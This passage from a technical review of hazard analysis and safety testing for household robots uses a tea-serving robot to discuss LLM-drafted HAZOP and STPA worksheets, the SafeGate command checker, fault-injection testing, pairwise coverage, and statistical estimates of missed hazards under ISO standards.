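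The quality of this list matters because it accounts for most of the improvement in the safety requirements. A language model scored the full method's requirements 7.97 overall, and 7.85 when the researchers removed the safety standards but kept the physical properties. With the standards alone, the score was 7.28, slightly below the 7.38 for plain prompting.

### Drafting HAZOP and STPA worksheets

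Other researchers have asked language models to carry out existing methods. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same diagram of a chemical plant and compared their worksheets with one written by experts. All four scored above 86% for similarity, and the cheapest cost about one US cent per worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid.

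A worksheet can look right but be wrong because a single word can reverse the meaning of a row. For example, "The thermometer reads too low, so the robot serves scalding tea" describes a real hazard. Changing "low" to "high" makes the row wrong, because a robot with that fault would wait too long and serve lukewarm tea. A measure of textual similarity would barely distinguish the two versions.

Lee and colleagues also found that most of the safeguards the models suggested were procedures. For the tea robot, that might mean telling users to hold the mug firmly instead of adding a sensor. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may produce a larger share of valid scenarios.

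Results for STPA vary widely. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out the analysis alone. Neither followed up properly on its earlier answers, which is a serious fault because STPA requires every unsafe control action to be traced to a hazard. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites two studies in which experts reviewed the output. Diemert and Weber found that 64% of a model's answers contained something useful, and Charalampidou and colleagues found that about half of the unsafe control actions from GPT-4 needed correction.

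Raeisdanaei and colleagues report much better results. They gave GPT-4o a control diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes, along with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the loss scenarios both correct and useful.

The figure for loss scenarios is questionable. The list of hazards came from a chapter of the *STPA Handbook* that also uses examples from other systems, and 22 of the 50 loss scenarios concerned those other systems. One describes a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The reviewers rated all 22 correct and useful, although the system being analysed was an aircraft's brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend this by arguing that a loss scenario need not involve a command in the diagram, but an engineer working on the brakes would delete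 the satellite scenario. They also acknowledge that GPT-4o's training data may have included the handbook.

Language models seem to search for hazards more thoroughly when given a checklist. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they explored problems systematically when they followed STPA's questions about missing, mistimed and prolonged commands. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) use ordinary software to enforce the checklist. Their program creates an empty slot for every combination of a command and one of the four kinds of unsafe control action, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

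The program creates slots for each command and the language model has to fill them, so the model can't stop after its first ten good answers. For "release the cup", it would have to cover releasing too early even if it had already described three vivid accidents involving spills. But a language model also draws up the list of commands. If it leaves out "pull the mug back", the program creates no slots for that command, and the finished table still looks complete.

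Even current models struggle to judge how serious a hazard is. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 analyses by certified car-safety engineers and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. Every case involved a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speed and traffic varied. The models were very good at naming the people at risk but poor at describing the chain of events, often leaving out details such as a slippery road or the distance to the next car.

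The models did badly at assigning the risk class, which depends on how severe the harm is, how often the situation arises and whether the driver can still avoid an accident. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare classes count as much as common ones. A program with a few fixed rules scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

As in the ARGOS study, step-by-step prompting often made the results worse. With ordinary examples in the prompt, the models put 14.9% of the cases that needed special safety measures into the class that needs none. When the prompt also asked them to write out their reasoning, the share rose to 41%. The study covers one fault in cars, so the figures may not apply to household robots. Still, a tester with 365 scenarios and time to run only 50 on a real robot shouldn't rely on a language model alone to choose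 the 50.

### What happens when experts review a model's list

Most of these researchers want experts to review the model's work. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), for example, see a role for models in the early stages of hazard identification, and in *AI-assisted HAZOP* they had experts check the output for a portable water system. Siddique argues, however, that reviewing a list instead of making one can narrow what experts look for.

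Siddique's example is a humanoid robot that cares for elderly people at home. A language model might produce a competent list of collisions and mechanical failures but miss how someone with dementia could respond to the robot. The reviewers then spend most of their time correcting the entries on collisions. If they think of the person with dementia, they may doubt themselves because the model didn't mention that hazard. Managers who have seen the model finish in minutes may also give the reviewers less time.

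This is a theory supported by research on how people use automation in other fields, not by an experiment with hazard analysts. Siddique's figure of 60% to 70% for the share of effort reviewers spend on checking is also an estimate, not a measurement. The concern is still reasonable, and there are simple ways to reduce it. The experts could make their own list first and then ask the model what is missing, or they could work separately from the model and merge the two lists. Both take more of the experts' time than reviewing a draft, which reduces the saving that made the model attractive.

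### SafeGate: analysing each command before the robot acts

Manufacturers would use ARGOS and the worksheet tools while they are still designing a robot. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, instead propose running a hazard analysis every time someone gives the robot a command. That way, nobody has to predict the commands, but no expert sees the analysis before the robot moves.

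The SafeGate system gives a language model the command, a description of the scene, any available information about the user, and the robot's capabilities. The model works through a matrix with three levels and four categories of hazard. At the task level, it considers only the command. It then adds the surroundings and finally the user, and must report any important information about the user that is missing.

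The four categories draw on ISO 13482 and ISO 12100, a general standard for machine safety. Physical hazards involve injury or damage, and psychological ones include fear and loss of privacy. Operational hazards arise when a task exceeds what the robot can do safely. Consequential hazards are dangers that remain after the robot has finished. For the tea task, the twelve cells might contain these entries:

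| Level | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Hot tea can scald | An arm reaching towards someone's chest can frighten them | A full mug may be too heavy for the gripper | Someone may later knock over the mug |
| Surroundings | A child is playing beside the armchair | The robot's camera records a private conversation | Dim light hides the mug's handle | The only free surface is the soft arm of the chair |
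| User | The person has a weak grip | The robot startles someone who is asleep | The robot can't tell whether the person is awake | The person forgets that the tea is there |

The system matches each hazard to a library of templates that Obi and colleagues wrote. Fixed rules, not the language model, then determine whether the robot may proceed. The system rejects a command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone. If critical information is missing, it prompts the user with a question. If a hazard matches no template, it prompts the user to create one, which is a lot to expect of an elderly person.

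For an accepted command, the templates supply a *task safety contract* with three kinds of condition. In the tea task, the contract might require the mug to stay upright throughout, the person to be awake before the robot lets go, and the robot to stop if a child comes within half a metre. Software checks the robot's plan against these conditions, then monitors them while the robot works.

If the robot breaks a condition, the monitor halts it and blocks every further action. That is sensible when the robot is holding a towel, but a robot halted with a full mug above someone's lap would stay there, because the monitor would also block it from putting the mug on the table.

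Obi and colleagues tested the decision stage on 230 written commands. They compared SafeGate with two language models given safety instructions and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check commands or plans against safety constraints.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands that led to a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
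| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot ask |

SafeGate also ran on GPT-4o, so its much higher acceptance of safe commands came from the added structure rather than a better model. The test doesn't separate the effect of the matrix from that of the templates and fixed rules. The benchmark had 100 unsafe commands, and a system that accepts none of them could still have a true error rate of about 3%. Obi and colleagues created both the templates and the benchmark, so a kind of hazard they overlooked could be missing from both.

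SafeGate's weakest result was on ambiguous commands, such as "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" when the robot doesn't know what the bottle contains. It asked a question in only 28.3% of such cases and otherwise went ahead or refused, whereas GPT-4o alone asked in 91.3%. Obi and colleagues accept that this needs work. The weakness matters a lot in a home, where the robot may not know that the person in the armchair can't feel her fingers.

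In a simulated home, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, including ones where the danger appeared only after the robot had finished. RoboGuard allowed 28 of the 30. The test included no safe tasks, so it couldn't show whether either system would block those by mistake. Obi and colleagues also tried the whole system on a real robot, but they describe those trials only in general terms and give no success rate.

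## Turning an analysis into tests and measuring what they cover

A worksheet row is too vague to run in a simulator. For "late release of the cup", a tester has to decide how late the release is, who is holding the cup and what counts as harm before any robot can pass or fail.

### From a worksheet row to a runnable test

Suppose the 220-cell tea worksheet includes this row:

| Step, parameter, guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
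| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release, recipient, late | Robot keeps hold of the mug after the person has a firm grip | Heavy mug keeps the weight reading above 500 grams | Person tugs, the fingers open suddenly and tea spills over her hand | None | Look for a change in weight |

This happens because the robot opens its fingers when the weight on them falls below 500 grams. An ordinary mug of tea weighs 600 grams, so when a person gently lifts it and takes 150 grams of that weight, the reading drops to 450 grams and the robot lets go. A stoneware mug might weigh 150 grams more. The same lift then leaves a reading of 600 grams, and the fingers stay closed.

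The tester first builds the starting scene. An awake adult sits in the armchair, and the robot holds out the stoneware mug with the tea at 60°C. The simulated person grips the handle, takes 150 grams of the weight, and pulls harder after one second if the mug doesn't move. Starting the run at the armchair saves time and avoids runs in which the robot spills the tea on the way. But it also excludes problems that begin earlier, such as a handle left slippery when the robot overfilled the mug.

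Next, the tester decides whether to inject the cause of the deviation or the deviation itself. A heavier mug injects the cause, and the test shows whether the robot lets go late. Delaying the command to open the fingers by two seconds makes every robot let go late, so the test shows whether anything else prevents the spill, such as an arm that moves along with the tug.

*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) injected eight kinds of fault into simulated robot arms, including hiding an object from the camera, changing an object's friction and delaying an arm's commands. The fault most like a late release changes when one arm lets go of a block relative to when the other is ready to take it. All 200 runs with this fault violated a safety requirement. The fault is effective, but a test that every run fails can't distinguish a good robot from a bad one. The heavy mug would be more useful for comparing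 robots, because a robot that checks for a change in weight should pass.

Before running a test, Tian and colleagues check that the task, the robot's AI model and the simulator start and run together without the fault, that the task contains the part the fault acts on, and that the simulator can measure the result. Only one of their six tasks includes a hand-over, so the release fault can't apply to the other five. They also discard settings that the simulator or the robot can't carry out, such as a mug in the tea task that is too heavy for the arm to lift. In a trial with 480 candidate tests, 81% were valid with all the checks in place, compared with 61% without the check on settings.

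During the run, the tester confirms that the change occurred. For the heavy mug, the sensor should read about 750 grams before the person touches it. The tester also has to confirm that the robot reached the dangerous situation, in this case that the person gripped the mug while the robot was still holding it. Tian and colleagues verified the intended change in all 1,600 runs of their first experiment, but the robot faced the intended danger in only 1,230 of them. In the other 370, it failed at the task in some ordinary way. The 699 runs with a safety violation make up 44% of all runs but 57% of those in which the robot faced the danger. If a tester counts the 370 as passes, a robot can look safe because it often fails at the task.

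The test oracle could require the robot to open its fingers within one second of the person getting a firm grip. With this rule alone, a robot could pass by letting go at the first touch, so the oracle also needs to fail any run in which the fingers open before the grip is firm or tea leaves the mug. It should check these conditions separately from whether the person ends up with the tea, because in one run that Tian and colleagues describe, an arm let go too early and still completed its task.

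The matched safe version uses the same scene with an ordinary mug, which the robot should hand over promptly. A robot that refuses to hand over either mug, or puts both on the side table, avoids the spill but raises a false alarm in the safe version. If the robot also holds on to the ordinary mug too long, the extra weight isn't the cause of the delay. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of tests for AI models that answer questions about images, applies a similar rule and counts a failure only if the model succeeds on the original input.

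The test itself can also raise false alarms. To check for this, Tian and colleagues repeated each run with the fault set to change nothing. None of these 1,600 control runs produced a false report of a safety violation. The researchers then repeated the original runs with the same settings and got matching behaviour every time.

They sort runs into six outcomes, which would look like this in the late-release test:

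| Outcome | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Infrastructure error | The simulator crashes |
| Invalid test | The mug's weight did not change, or the weight record is missing |
| Danger not reached | The person answers the phone and never takes the mug |
| Ordinary failure | The robot turns away with the mug before the person can take hold |
| Safe handling | The robot feels the lift and lets go in time |
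| Safety failure | The robot holds on, the person tugs and tea spills |

Only the last two outcomes show how the robot handles the hazard, so a score that divides safety failures by all six kinds of run will make the robot look safer than it is.

### Covering every pair of conditions

The late-release test changes only one thing, but accidents often happen only when two things change together. The 220 cells form 24,090 pairs, and the number of combinations of conditions around the robot grows even faster. If the team varies five factors in the hand-over and gives each one four values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

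*Pairwise testing* reduces the number by requiring only that every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of each other factor. Sixteen tests are enough:

| Test | Mug | Fill | Grip | Person | Surroundings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Light | Quarter | Firm | Alert | Quiet |
| 2 | Light | Half | Loose | Drowsy | Dim light |
| 3 | Light | Three-quarters | Fingertips | Asleep | Child nearby |
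| 4 | Light | Full | Open palm | On the phone | Dog nearby |
| 5 | Ordinary | Quarter | Loose | On the phone | Child nearby |
| 6 | Ordinary | Half | Firm | Asleep | Dog nearby |
| 7 | Ordinary | Three-quarters | Open palm | Drowsy | Quiet |
| 8 | Ordinary | Full | Fingertips | Alert | Dim light |
| 9 | Heavy | Quarter | Fingertips | Drowsy | Dog nearby |
| 10 | Heavy | Half | Open palm | Alert | Child nearby |
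| 11 | Heavy | Three-quarters | Firm | On the phone | Dim light |
| 12 | Heavy | Full | Loose | Asleep | Quiet |
| 13 | Two-handled | Quarter | Open palm | Asleep | Dim light |
| 14 | Two-handled | Half | Fingertips | On the phone | Quiet |
| 15 | Two-handled | Three-quarters | Loose | Alert | Dog nearby |
| 16 | Two-handled | Full | Firm | Drowsy | Child nearby |

Five factors with four values each form ten pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 value pairs, for a total of 160. Each test covers ten value pairs, one for each pair of factors, so sixteen tests cover all 160 exactly once. No smaller suite can cover them all, because mug and fill alone have 16 combinations and each test covers only one.

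Engineers call such a suite a *covering array*, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several tools that build them, including ACTS and PICT. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) explains that the number of tests needed to cover small groups of factors grows much more slowly than the number of full combinations. Twenty factors with four values each have more than a trillion combinations, but a few dozen tests can cover every pair of values.

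Impossible combinations complicate this. Test 6 calls for a sleeping person with a firm grip. If the team deletes it, the suite also loses nine possible pairs, such as an ordinary mug that is half full. Here the team can replace the test with two others, one with a firm grip and an alert person and one with an open palm and a sleeping person. In larger suites, constraints like this make it much harder to find the smallest set of tests, and engineers often build a suite without the constraints and then patch it.

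Pairwise testing can easily miss hazards that need three conditions. The five factors have 640 combinations of three values, and the sixteen tests cover 160 of them, or 25%. For example, the person most likely to have trouble with a late release is awake, has a loose grip and is taking a heavy mug. The only test with a heavy mug and a loose grip is test 12, where the person is asleep and the robot shouldn't let go at all. The suite therefore covers every pair of values but doesn't test a late release to the person most at risk. Covering all combinations of three would take 64 tests, far fewer than the 1,024 needed to cover every combination of all five factors.

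Even running all 1,024 tests can miss some combinations, depending on how the factors were chosen. In the tea task, "child nearby" and "dim light" are values of the same factor, so no test has a child in dim light. The team should make lighting and who is nearby separate factors. *M$^3$-Test* makes the general point that what pairwise coverage guarantees depends on how testers divide conditions into factors.

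Pairs can also go untested because the robot stops early. If it stops as soon as it detects a child, tests 3, 5, 10 and 16 end before the hand-over. Each of these was the only test of six pairs that don't involve the child, such as a heavy mug that is half full. The suite then exercises 24 fewer pairs than it appears to, and the tester will miss this without checking which runs reached the hand-over.

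Each value also stands for a range. "Heavy" might mean 450 grams or 900, and a robot with a fixed limit may change its behaviour in between. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore combines two-way or three-way coverage with tests at the edges of each range. For the tea robot, the tester would add cases where the sensor reads just above and just below 500 grams. Each test also needs repeated runs, because a robot with learned behaviour may not act the same way every time. If it fails a test one time in ten, a single run will miss the failure 90% of the time.

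### Kinds of coverage

A team can report coverage as a percentage of cells, combinations, hazard types or observed failures. Covering 100% of one set can still leave many gaps in the others.

| Kind of coverage | What it is a share of | What 100% can still miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cells | Worksheet cells | A hazard that needs two deviations or a particular kind of person |
| Combinations | Pairs or larger groups of listed conditions | Other steps of the task and larger combinations |
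| Hazard types | Categories on a list, such as burns | Most of the ways in which each type can happen |
| Observed failures | Distinct failures that a larger set of tests has revealed | Failures that the larger set never produced |

The sixteen hand-over tests have 100% pairwise coverage, but they all test the release of the mug. If the team considers 90 cells meaningful and 25 of these belong to the release step, at least 65 cells remain untested. Another team might write one test for each of the 90 cells and use the same alert adult every time. That team would cover every meaningful cell without testing the robot with a sleeping person.

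Coverage of hazard types is the easiest to inflate. One test in which the robot spills tea on someone's lap covers "burns", and a second test with a hot pan doesn't raise the figure. Testing more cells does raise cell coverage, but it may not cover any new hazards, because many cells can lead to the same one, as in Guiochet's study of the robotic walker.

Coverage of observed failures is closest to what a robot's owner cares about, but measuring it requires a large reference set. Suppose the team runs all 1,024 combinations and finds 30 distinct failures. If the sixteen tests find 12 of them, the small suite covers 40% of the observed failures. *M$^3$-Test* similarly uses a complete library of tests to see which failures a reduced suite finds. It also cites evidence that tests can activate more of a neural network's neurons without finding more defects. However, the observed failures are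 specific to one robot. A model with a better gripper will fail in different places, so the 40% may not apply to it.

Researchers who test self-driving cars use similar measures. *Requirements coverage* is the share of written requirements that the tests check, and *situation coverage* is the share of possible situations, inside and outside the vehicle, that the tests include. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed 26 publications and found requirements coverage the most common and situation coverage the least common, at 23%. Situation coverage seems more important for a home, because a robot can meet a requirement such as "never let go before the person has a firm grip" when the person is in one armchair and fail it when they are in another. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle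 testing* (2025) adds that situation coverage can include how often each situation came up, which would reveal a suite that has 200 tests with alert adults and only one with a sleeping person.

Whichever set the team chooses, it should count only valid tests. Tian and colleagues report targeted and valid coverage separately. They targeted 74 combinations of task, robot model and fault, and 63 of those had a valid test.

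The main objection to all these measures is that they only measure coverage of a set somebody wrote down, which may be incomplete. The tea worksheet, for example, leaves out what is in the kettle. If someone adds that as a sixth parameter, a suite that covered every cell drops from 100% to 83% coverage, although the robot and its tests haven't changed. Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee a complete list of hazards, because a system's operating life and surroundings have no fixed limits. In their view, hazard analysis can classify the logical types of hazard, but engineers still have to supply the particular cases from knowledge and intuition.

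In *We know how to build smarter robots*, Kolhar (2026), a test engineer at the humanoid-robot company Figure AI, goes further and argues that listing test cases stops working for fully autonomous robots. Kolhar wants to replace it with statistical coverage and formal safety guarantees. But a formal guarantee also depends on a model. A proof that the robot never releases a mug to a sleeping person is only as reliable as the model's definition of "asleep" and the camera's ability to detect it.

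The objection is correct. A coverage figure can reveal a cell that the testers forgot, but not a column missing from their table. A team can do somewhat better by measuring its suite against a list that other people made using a different method. For example, scoring the tests from the tea worksheet against the environmental survey from Bristol would show that none of them includes a wet floor.

### Estimating what is missing

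Two independent lists also make it possible to estimate how many hazards are on neither. Suppose one team finds 60 hazards in the tea task and another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The first team found 30 of the second team's 50, or 60%. If it found 60% of all hazards, its own 60 imply a total of 100:

total ≈ (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Together, the teams found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different hazards, so about 20 remain unseen. Ecologists use this *capture–recapture* method to count animals, and engineers use it to estimate defects. It needs only the number of defects that each of two inspectors found alone and the number that both found, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes. Chance makes the estimate imprecise, and with these numbers the usual formula gives a 95% range of roughly 4 to 35 unseen hazards.

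The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find, but some hazards are much harder to find than others. Suppose the tea task has 40 obvious hazards that any team will find and 100 obscure ones that each team has a 10% chance of finding. Each team would then list about 50 hazards, with about 41 on both lists. Together they would have found about 59 of the 140 hazards. The formula would estimate a total of 61, so the teams would think they had missed two hazards when they had missed 81. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) found that wrong assumptions had a significant effect on every estimator it examined.

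Lists from teams that share training or accident reports will also overlap too much, which makes the estimate of what is missing too low. Running the same language model twice is an extreme case, because both lists miss the same kinds of hazards. Teams with very different expertise can produce lists that overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. In the MammoBot study, SHARD led to 20 changes and STPA to 14, with seven in common, so the formula gives a total of 40. That is probably too high, because the researchers had limited STPA to avoid overlap.

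The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same hazard. If a stricter judge accepts only 25 matches between the lists of 60 and 50, the estimated total rises to 120, and the estimated number of hazards that neither team found rises from 20 to 35.

The *Good–Turing estimate* uses test runs instead of lists, and *STADS* (2018) applies it to software tests. The tester sorts the behaviour in each run into kinds, then divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. The result estimates the chance that the next run will show a new kind of behaviour. If 500 random hand-overs produce 20 kinds of behaviour and 10 of these occur only once, the chance is about 10/500, or 2%.

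Many behaviours seen only once suggest that more are still to come, whereas a tester who keeps seeing the same 20 behaviours has probably seen most of the common ones. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if no run has shown an error, any error must be among the kinds of behaviour not yet seen. The 2% is then also an upper estimate of the chance that the next run will show an error.

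This estimate works only if the tester draws each run at random from the same range of situations. The sixteen pairwise tests are unsuitable because the team chose them to be as different as possible. If each produced a different kind of behaviour, the estimate would be 16/16, or 100%. It also depends on how finely the tester divides behaviour into kinds. And the 2% could come from one common behaviour that the tester has missed by chance or from a hundred rare ones, some of which might be deadly.

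When testers see no failures, they can use a simpler bound. If the robot fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean runs, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 clean hand-overs, the rate could still be 1%, or about 11 failures a year in a home where the robot serves three hot drinks a day.

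To show that fewer than one hand-over in 100,000 fails, the testers would need 300,000 runs without a failure. At ten seconds per run, one simulator would take about five weeks. That is feasible, but nobody could do that many runs with real people and hot tea.

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, and that the oracle catches every failure. If all 300 hand-overs involve the same alert adult, they provide very little evidence about hand-overs to a grandmother with weak hands. A simulator that models grip badly could produce 300,000 runs without a failure for a hand-over that fails in the first real home. The bound also assumes that the robot stays the same, so if engineers correct a failure or the manufacturer updates the model, the count strictly has to start again from zero.

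Only capture–recapture estimates how many hazards are missing. The Good–Turing estimate and the 3/*n* bound give probabilities, which are more useful to a manufacturer that wants to know how often something will go wrong. None of the three methods can identify a missing hazard or account for hazards that the teams or the simulator had no chance of finding.

### What safety standards ask for

A manufacturer can't avoid responsibility for a hazard by leaving it off the list. According to Dogramadzi and colleagues, UK practice requires manufacturers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If harm remains possible, a manufacturer has to show that nobody could have foreseen it, that further precautions were not reasonably practicable, or that it lay outside the manufacturer's responsibility. A completed worksheet is useful evidence of a serious search, but it would be poor protection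 if it left out something any parent would have mentioned, such as a toddler grabbing the mug.

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, gives designers procedures for identifying hazards in the relevant phases of a machine's life, evaluating the risks, and removing the hazards or sufficiently reducing the risks. For a household robot, those phases would include cleaning and repair as well as serving tea. According to ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, the 2010 edition does not deal with harm to domestic animals or property, so it would not cover a scalded dog or a ruined carpet. A replacement is being prepared but is late. *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026), a page about the newest draft from the German standards body DIN, lists 14 September 2026 as the deadline for public comments.

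ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, is more specific. The 2014 edition lists hazards expected to be common. Such lists set the same minimum for every manufacturer and give testers something to check, but they are likely to be incomplete for a robot that accepts open-ended requests. In June 2026, the second edition was a final draft awaiting approval. ISO says it covers service robots for personal and professional use and indicates how far it covers each hazard.

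ISO 21448 deals with unknown hazards more directly than any other standard, but it applies only to road vehicles, so a maker of household robots can borrow its approach but can't claim to comply with it. It concerns the *safety of the intended functionality*, which means avoiding unreasonable risk from a system that has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation. ISO (2022) gives the example of a system that can't perceive its surroundings correctly, and notes that machine learning makes such problems relevant. A robot that mistakes a sleeper's open hand for a request for tea has the same kind of problem. The standard also covers misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The 2022 edition is the first, and ISO has marked it for revision.

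ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The scenario in which a half-full mug makes the tea robot let go too soon is unknown and hazardous until the team fills in its worksheet. It then becomes known and hazardous, and after a successful repair, known and harmless. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the aim as minimizing the unknown hazardous group.

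*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that the standard requires manufacturers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. In both groups, risk depends on the severity and frequency of the scenarios as well as their number. The standard gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, but it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

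Repeatedly finding and repairing hazards works well if a few of them cause most of the risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that this approach may become too expensive if the risk comes from a very large number of rare events. For example, if a thousand different hazards each cause one accident per million hand-overs, together they cause one accident per thousand hand-overs. A team that removes ten of these hazards reduces the accident rate by only 1%.

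For this reason, a manufacturer needs to keep collecting evidence after it sells the robot. ISO 21448 has a phase for monitoring vehicles in use, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) says this includes checking whether the estimate of remaining risk at the time of release was accurate. For the tea robot, the manufacturer could record sudden tugs, emergency stops and dropped mugs, with the owner's permission. If the robot had passed 300,000 simulated hand-overs and then dropped three mugs in its first 1,000 real ones, the manufacturer would know that the simulator had left something out.

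## Whether systematic generation finds more than hand-listing

A HAZOP worksheet usually contains more entries than a list someone writes in an afternoon, but the extra entries may all describe the same hazard, such as spilt tea. They are worth the effort only if they lead testers to hazards that a careful person writing a list by hand would have missed.

### A fair comparison

Researchers could find out by giving the same tea-serving robot to two groups of teams. One group would use HAZOP or STPA, and the other would list hazards by hand. Every team would have the same mix of skills, 18 hours for its analysis (about what the 220-cell tea worksheet takes) and 500 runs in a simulator. Referees who didn't know which team had written which test would then merge duplicates, discard anything physically impossible and count the distinct hazards.

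The referees should count hazards that could hurt someone separately from hazards that the tested robot failed to handle. A robot with an excellent gripper may pass every test with a wet mug handle, but another robot may drop the mug. The referees should also rate how serious each hazard is. Otherwise, ten ways to leave a ring on the table would count for more than one way to scald a child.

The comparison needs more than one team per method, because some teams are better than others. Suppose the number of hazards found by teams using the same method has a standard deviation of eight. Ten teams per method would usually be enough to detect a difference of ten hazards between the methods. Detecting a difference of five would take about forty teams per method, or 1,440 hours of meetings in total.

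No published study seems to have compared systematic generation with hand-listing on a household robot. Guiochet came fairly close with the robotic walker. HAZOP-UML found sixteen hazards and a workshop found six, but HAZOP-UML also took much more work. The experiment with students in Stuttgart gave each method similar time but had no group that simply brainstormed. ARGOS's scenarios got higher ratings than those from plain prompting, but nobody counted the distinct hazards in them.

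### EAST: 600 tests for each method

The nearest evidence comes from EAST (Embodied AI Safety Testing), because Tian and colleagues compared several ways of choosing tests, using the same simulated robot and the same number of tests for each. They began with 107 descriptions of hazards and failures from 15 papers. They sorted these entries, two experts reviewed the sorting, and 81 remained as evidence of a safety problem rather than an ordinary failure to finish a task. They linked these problems to the eight faults that EAST injects.

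| Fault | Closest HAZOP guide word |
| --- | --- |
| Hide the target object from the camera | No |
| Leave the target out of the instruction | Part of |
| Swap two objects or two arms in the instruction | Reverse |
| Move or turn an object | Other than |
| Change an object's friction | More or less |
| Change a command to the gripper | Other than |
| Delay one arm's commands | Late |
| Change when one arm lets go relative to when the other is ready | Before or after |

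The right-hand column is an interpretation. Tian and colleagues took the faults from the literature, not from a HAZOP study, so their results are only indirect evidence about guide words. EAST systematically uses a list that people collected, so it would miss a danger that none of the 15 papers described.

The simulated robot had two arms and was given six tasks: passing a block from one arm to the other, hitting a block with a hammer, putting a container on a plate, placing a burger and fries, opening a microwave and adjusting a bottle. Two AI models, ACT and RDT, controlled it in turn. ACT used camera images and joint positions, and RDT also received a written instruction.

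Five of the faults apply to all six tasks and both models, which gives 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 combinations. The two instruction faults apply only to RDT and add 12. The release fault can occur only during a hand-over, so it adds two, for a total of 74.

After its validity checks, EAST removes duplicate tests and spreads the rest across tasks, models and faults. Tian and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods. Random valid sampling draws from faults and settings that pass the basic checks, without removing duplicates or spreading out the tests. The fixed-rules method takes the first fault that applies and uses a typical setting.

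Each method got ten tests for every pair of task and model, and the team repeated the whole comparison five times, which makes 600 tests per method.

| Method | Valid tests | Combinations targeted in each round | Combinations with a valid test in each round | Valid tests with a safety violation | Kinds of safety failure, all rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAST | 515 | 74 of 74 | 63 | 35.3% | 27 |
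| Random valid sampling | 546 | 59–63 of 74 | 53–59 | 36.1% | 39 |
| Fixed rules | 600 | 12 of 74 | 12 | 41.3% | 8 |

EAST's full coverage is less impressive than it looks, because no pair of task and model has more than eight possible faults. Ten tests per pair can cover them all, and EAST deliberately spreads its tests out. Random choice also does well with ten tests. Picking evenly among the possible faults would reach about 61 of the 74 combinations on average, in the middle of the range Tian and colleagues observed.

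Spreading tests out helps more when tests are scarce. Suppose the tea worksheet has 90 meaningful cells and the team can run only 90 tests on a real robot. A systematic suite could test every cell once, whereas 90 random tests would miss about 33 cells on average. With 450 random tests in a simulator, the team would miss fewer than one cell on average.

The violation rates can't show which method is best. EAST and random valid sampling had rates too close to separate, and the fixed rules had the highest rate mainly because they kept using one effective fault. That fault was probably hiding the target object, which appears in about twice as many of the published records as any other. When Tian and colleagues tried each fault 200 times in an earlier experiment, hiding the object caused a violation in 42.5% of runs, more than any other fault except the badly timed release. The fixed rules produced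 248 violations but only eight kinds of failure, an average of 31 per kind, and a tester learns little from repeats of the same failure.

### How wider coverage can reveal fewer kinds of failure

EAST tried more combinations than random valid sampling but found fewer kinds of failure (27 versus 39). This can happen because coverage measures what the tester changed, while the number of kinds depends on what the robot did. Tian and colleagues summarise the safety-relevant behaviour in each run as a *signature* and count runs with the same signature as one kind. One fault can produce several signatures at different settings, and several faults can produce the same signature.

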